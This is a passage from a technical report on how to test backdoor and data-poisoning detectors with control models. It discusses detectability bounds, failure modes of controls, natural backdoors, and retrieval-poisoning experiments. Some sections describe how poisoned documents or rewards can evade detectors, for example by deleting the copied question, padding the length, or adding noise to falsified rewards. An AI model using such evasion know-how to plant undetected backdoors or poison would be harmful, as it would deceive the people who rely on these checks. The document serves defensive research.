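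$$R = \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean}) + \tfrac12 \Pr(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{backdoored}).$$

A detector that guesses has a risk of 1/2. Pichler and colleagues require a single detector to keep the risk below a limit $r$ for every possible pair of clean and backdoor distributions that differ enough. They measure the difference by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and require it to be at least $1-\beta$. If there are infinitely many possible data points and $\beta$ is above zero, no detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2. If there are $|X|$ possible data points, the training set must contain at least roughly

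$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2r}}$$

examples, even if the detector can inspect all of them and knows the clean distribution exactly.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. The attacker draws the backdoor examples from a large, secret, random collection of data points. Each example looks like a random clean one, so only repeats could reveal that the examples come from a limited collection. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the collection's size. For CIFAR-10, with $\beta = 0.001$ and a permitted risk of 10%, the bound is about $10^{3697}$ training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about 60.

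These are worst cases over all distributions, including ones unlike real photographs, such as clean data spread evenly over every possible arrangement of pixels. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any particular attack on a real dataset is undetectable. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number of possible data points is small enough relative to the training set. They conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack or the data.

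If the worst-case risk is 1/2, the detection rate for the worst backdoor can be no higher than the false positive rate. A detector with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean models would then catch at most 5% of models with that backdoor. Only positive controls that use the same attack would reveal this failure.

Pichler and colleagues add that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rates reported for clean ones. They offer no survey to support this, and there were already exceptions, including *CBD*. Several recent papers report more, but unevenly. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests its detector on clean models and reports false positive rates of 5.2–7.6% in eight settings, against a target of 5%. These rates are shares of prompts, with 50 prompts for calibration and 50 for testing, so they don't show how the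 rate varies between separately trained clean models. *IDEA* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, compares seven detectors of backdoored inputs, including its own. By its own account, *IDEA* is the only one of the seven whose original paper specifies a false positive bound that holds for a finite sample. Berta and colleagues do count models rather than prompts, but even if their detector flagged none of the 25 clean models in their varied test pool, the upper bound on its false positive rate would be 11%.

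## How controls fail and how to tell

A low false positive rate on control runs means little if the controls didn't test what the researcher meant them to test. A detector can stay silent on a control even though it responds to generic change, and it can flag a control even though it is specific to poisoning. Each of these failures has a typical symptom and a check that can identify it:

| What went wrong | Misleading result | Symptom | Check |
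|---|---|---|---|
| The control changed nothing | Silence | The control policy is as close to clean policies as they are to one another | Measure the change in the policy |
| The control was too weak | Silence | The score rises with the dose but stays below the threshold | Vary the dose |
| The detector cannot fire under the control's conditions | Silence | Poisoned runs under the same conditions are silent too | Run a positive control |
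| The designer tuned the detector on this kind of control | Silence | Fresh runs of the same kind are silent, but other kinds raise alarms | Hold out a new kind of control |
| The control installed the mechanism by accident | Alarm | Alarms cluster on runs that show the target behaviour | Test every control for the target behaviour |
| The control brought in a cue of its own | Usually an alarm | One version of the control raises alarms and an equivalent version doesn't | Make the same change in a second way |

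### Silence for the wrong reason

Suppose clean policies score about 0.3 on a detector with a threshold of 1.0, and a control trained with noisy rewards scores 0.4. The detector may be insensitive to reward noise, or there may have been too little noise to matter. If doubling the noise raises the score to 0.6 and doubling it again raises it to 1.1, the detector responds to noise and the first control was too weak. If the score stays near 0.4 as added noise moves the policy further from the clean ones, the detector is insensitive to reward noise.

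Varying the dose doesn't help if the control's conditions keep the detector from ever raising an alarm, as heavy training noise can with BIRD. Only poisoned runs under the same conditions would reveal that the detector misses poisoning there.

Tuning a detector to its controls is harder to notice. A classifier trained on poisoned policies and on clean policies that learned from noisy rewards could learn to treat any trace of noise as a sign that a policy is clean. It would then pass a test on new policies trained with noisy rewards, because they carry the same trace. But it might wrongly flag a different kind of control, such as a clean policy trained with an extra penalty for battery use. An attacker could also evade the classifier by adding noise to the falsified rewards, so the positive controls should include policies trained on rewards that are both falsified and noisy.

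### Alarms for the wrong reason

A control can acquire the attacker's behaviour by accident. In the two-action example, a random reward change of the same size as the attack made the attacker's action the better one in 27% of draws. Random rewards can also strengthen habits that a language model already has.

Suppose a detector flags 5 of 20 reward controls, an apparent false positive rate of 25%. A behaviour test then finds the target behaviour in 6 of the 20 runs, 4 of which the detector had flagged. The detector therefore missed 2 runs with the behaviour and wrongly flagged 1 of the 14 without it, a false positive rate of 7%. The researcher must test all 20 runs, because testing only the 5 flagged runs would correct the false positive count without revealing the 2 misses.

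Other alarms come from a side effect of the control that poisoning doesn't share. The models that Khilar trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate raised false alarms because their weights had moved unusually little. One way to detect such a side effect is to make the intended change with a second method. If two controls move the policy equally far and only one raises alarms, the detector is responding to something other than how far the policy moved. This comparison needs more than one run of each control, because the seed alone can determine whether a detector raises an alarm, as it did with activation clustering.

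### Testing one cue at a time

A control's own cue can also make a detector look weaker than it is. Experiments with poisoned documents show this in retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model along with the user's question. An attacker poisons the collection by adding documents that support a false answer.

Poisoning the documents a model retrieves doesn't change its weights, as training-time poisoning does, and deleting the documents ends the attack. There is no training run to repeat with a new seed. A researcher can also change one sentence of a poisoned document and keep everything else the same. This is impossible in reinforcement learning, because changing one reward changes the data that follow.

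Kumar and Sahaym (2026) tested ten defences on general, medical, financial and legal documents in their preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. They reversed the usual design of a control by keeping the harmful claim and removing a side effect of how researchers write poisoned documents, so a sound detector should still raise an alarm.

PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, produces one of these side effects because its code puts the target question, word for word, in front of every poisoned passage. Another is that poisoned passages are often much shorter or longer than genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym could verify that 8 of 21 published evaluations of defences used poison containing the question, and 5 others had a length or repetition cue instead. In one of those five, the clean passages all had 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999.

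They compared five versions of the poison:

1. The original attack, unmodified.
2. The same text with the target question deleted.
3. The original text padded until its length is normal for the collection.
4. Text with both changes.
5. A genuine passage in which only the target fact is false, also padded to a normal length.

An edited passage counts as a successful attack only if the system still retrieves it, the false claim is intact and the detector lets it through. Without the retrieval condition, some results would look much worse for the detectors than they are. On medical documents with both cues removed, Kumar and Sahaym's own learned detector missed all the poison that the system retrieved, but the edit had disabled most of the attack, and the system retrieved only 18% of the poison.

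Kumar and Sahaym also built two deliberately crude detectors. One only counts words, and the other only checks whether the passage contains the question. Both caught all the original poison in the medical collection. After padding, the word counter missed 99.9% of it, while the question checker still missed practically none. Deleting the question from PoisonedRAG's own passages for the general collection raised the question checker's miss rate from 0% to 88%, but the word counter still ranked poisoned passages above clean ones about as well as before (AUROC 0.81 with the question and 0.86 without). A researcher who ran only one of these controls would wrongly conclude that one of the crude detectors doesn't rely on a shortcut.

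The same thing happened with their learned detector, which uses many features. The table gives the rise in its miss rate, in percentage points:

| Control | Medical documents | Financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the question | 0.9 | 42.1 |
| Match the length | 98.3 | 1.4 |

The detector would look robust on medical documents and fragile on financial ones if tested with only the first control, and the reverse if tested with only the second.

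Padding also changes how predictable the text is, which affects some detectors. These detectors use a language model to measure predictability, averaged over a passage's tokens, and treat unpredictable text as suspicious. On medical documents, one such detector missed 6% of the original poison and 36% after padding with ordinary sentences. For RAGuard, a published filter that also uses predictability, the share missed rose from 0% to 52%. When Kumar and Sahaym instead padded the poison to the same length with the same words in random order, both detectors caught all of it. Fluent padding makes the average token more predictable and scrambled padding makes it less predictable, so neither isolates length for these detectors. Kumar and Sahaym withdrew their claim that both detectors depend on length, which had been the leading result of an earlier draft.

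Their learned detector had a miss rate of 98.6% with scrambled padding, which confirmed the weakness. Removing document length from its inputs reduced the miss rate to about 3%, so the detector had learned to treat longer documents as safe. TrustRAG, a filter that removes groups of very similar passages, also failed with every kind of padding. Kumar and Sahaym conclude that length matters here too, but padding may also have made the poisoned passages too dissimilar for TrustRAG to group.

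The padding control replaced one length cue with another in the legal collection, where every clean passage has 150 words. The padded poison was almost always longer, so a detector that flagged the longest passages would have had an AUROC of about 0.98.

Kumar and Sahaym write that "a single ablation is never evidence" and recommend running at least two controls and reporting those that have no effect. The same advice applies to training. Adding noise to the rewards changes many of them, but it also slows learning and may lower the return. A second control can change just as many rewards without noise by shifting them by a constant, in a task where this is harmless. If the detector then raises an alarm only on the noisy control, this suggests that it is reacting to the noise or its effects on learning.

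The experiments are small, with 40 test questions per collection. Kumar and Sahaym wrote most of the poison themselves from published templates, but the comparison with and without the question used the original attackers' text. In that comparison, deleting the question raised RAGuard's miss rate from 19% to 76%, although the system still retrieved 93% of the poisoned passages.

### Triggers that nobody planted

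Some clean models respond to trigger-like inputs even when the control is well designed. In the 2021 paper *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues described a clean image classifier that could tell hummingbirds from juncos. When they stamped a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak onto pictures of hummingbirds, the model labelled 78% of them as juncos. They call this a natural backdoor, and Reese and colleagues call it a natural trojan. Nobody planted it, so it isn't a backdoor in the sense used elsewhere in this report.

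Natural backdoors, which arise without poisoning, caused many of the false positives in TrojAI. In the programme's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Some models had to distinguish road signs that differed only in a small symbol, so a patch resembling the symbol was enough to change the label. When the detector ABS searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, the maximum size of the planted triggers, it flagged over 400 clean models.

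EX-RAY filters these alarms by comparing two sets of neurons. One set distinguishes the two classes in ordinary pictures, and the other distinguishes pictures with the suspected trigger from those without it. If the sets largely overlap, the trigger probably consists of normal features of the target class, so EX-RAY dismisses the alarm. It removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives but caused up to 30% more misses.

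The next year, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues) reported 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet, with at least one in every model. The preprint's description of its methods lists only 54 models (40 for images and 14 for text), and the published version, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), also gives 54. In one image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture changed the model's label to a chosen one for 94% of 50,000 test images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made a text model misclassify 90% of them.

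Tao and colleagues searched for inputs resembling 20 known attacks, with changes no larger than the attackers had used. Some of these limits allowed large changes. One attack mixes half of another picture into the image, and its natural version worked almost every time. The researchers don't find this surprising, and it is doubtful whether such a mixture is still a picture of the original object. Another attack slightly bends the lines in an image, and its natural version worked only 31.5% of the time on average. The number of clean models a detector flags will therefore depend on the kind of trigger it searches for.

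### Is such an alarm a false positive?

EX-RAY treats an alarm on a natural backdoor as a false positive and argues that model makers shouldn't be blamed for similarities between classes. The two cases also call for different responses, since users can keep using a naturally vulnerable model with care but should not use a sabotaged one.

The two papers on natural backdoors in downloaded models give reasons for the opposite answer, that the alarm is correct. Their definition of a backdoor vulnerability requires an accurate model and a trigger that reliably changes its output without changing what a human would see. It doesn't matter how the trigger came to work, because an attacker can exploit it either way.

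If the detector is supposed to find poisoning, clean models with natural backdoors are valuable negative controls, and discarding them would make the test too easy. But training more of them on the same data with new seeds may add little. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the same data, and triggers found in one worked 81–96% of the time in the others. Many triggers also survived retraining with different settings. They conclude that the dataset is the main cause of natural backdoors. Fifty clean models trained on one dataset may therefore share a natural backdoor, and a detector may flag nearly all of them or nearly none. A researcher needs controls trained on many datasets to learn how common alarms from natural backdoors are.

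If the detector is instead meant to find exploitable triggers, a clean model that has one is a positive control, and failing to flag it is a false negative. The researcher then needs models without exploitable triggers as negative controls, but there may not be any, since all 54 models had at least one. Labelling models as vulnerable or not would then be of little use. It would be better to report how small a trigger can be and how often it works, and compare these figures across models.

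If a detector claims to recognise tampering, an alarm on a model that has a working trigger but was trained on unaltered data and rewards is a false positive. This differs from the case of the faulty warehouse sensor, which altered the data or rewards without anyone intending it. The alarm may still reveal a serious weakness, so a report should list it separately from alarms on models with no working trigger.

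### Searching without knowing the attacker's aim

In language models, trigger-like behaviour is often useful. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who developed the ToxScreen benchmark, give the example of a prompt that begins with "Respond Spanish:", which makes the model answer in Spanish. The phrase works much like a trigger, but it isn't an attack. They argue that a model contains a nearly infinite number of such behaviours, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aim will get many false positives. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so the defender has to know what to look for.

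Controls can address part of this argument. "Respond Spanish:" presumably works in clean versions of the same model too, so a detector that compares the suspect model with clean ones can ignore it. Khilar's detector does something similar, and it found pieces of the trigger without using information about the attacker's aim. A backdoor that leaves no trace in ordinary behaviour may therefore still leave one in the weights. But the detector needs trusted models for comparison, and the ToxScreen paper rules out access to such models as unrealistic. Without trusted models, the defender has no easy way to subtract normal behaviour, and the argument is much stronger.

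Controls cannot show which of the remaining triggers are harmful. Suppose a company trains its model to switch to a formal style whenever a message begins with its customer code. The clean models lack this behaviour, so the comparison flags it. The researcher can train controls with harmless triggers of this kind and measure how often the detector flags them. But even a precise rate would not show whether the trigger in a suspect model is a customer code or an attack. Someone has to examine what the trigger does and find out whether the owner wanted it.

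Knowing the aim of the poisoning doesn't eliminate false positives either. Hughes and colleagues tested a search that uses this knowledge. It adds each candidate, either the planted trigger or one of about 24,000 random tokens, to some 150 prompts, then ranks the candidates by how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour. Only the planted trigger counts as a correct answer. According to the LessWrong post, many other tokens also made poisoned models comply with harmful requests, and in one model, Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

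As with natural backdoors, whether those other tokens are false positives depends on what the defender wants to find. A matched clean control can at least help explain them. If the tokens also work in the control, the weakness came from the original model or the ordinary fine-tuning. If they work only in the poisoned model, the poisoned examples probably caused the weakness, though not necessarily through the trigger.

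### Reading the pattern of alarms

Before interpreting a pattern of alarms, researchers should check that the detector works as intended. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym reported that a published detector called DRS flagged 94.5% of clean medical documents. They had calibrated their version on only 199 documents, too few for the 384 numbers that described each document. After they corrected this, the rate fell to 3.5%.

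In the table below, "alarm" means the detector flags runs at a rate above a limit set in advance, and "silent" means the data rule out a rate above that limit. The readings depend on the controls used, and they assume that the poisoning worked, the controls matched its dose, and none of the control policies learned the target behaviour.

| Poisoned runs | Clean stochasticity | New seeds | Harmless reward changes | Reading |
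|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Silent | Silent | Silent | Supports a poisoning-specific signature, until another kind of control raises alarms |
| Alarm | Silent | Silent | Alarm | The detector responds to altered rewards, a changed objective or their side effects |
| Alarm | Silent | Alarm | Alarm | The detector probably responds to any retraining |
| Alarm | Silent | Alarm | Silent | Suspicious if the reward controls also had new seeds; check whether they reused the reference model's seed |
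| Alarm | Alarm | Silent | Silent | The detector responds to unpredictable behaviour or to noise in the measurement |
| Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | The detector responds to any difference from the reference, or its threshold is too low |
| Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | The detector misses this attack, so its silence on the controls says nothing about specificity |
| Silent | Alarm on at least one control | | | The score follows generic change and may even fall with poisoning |
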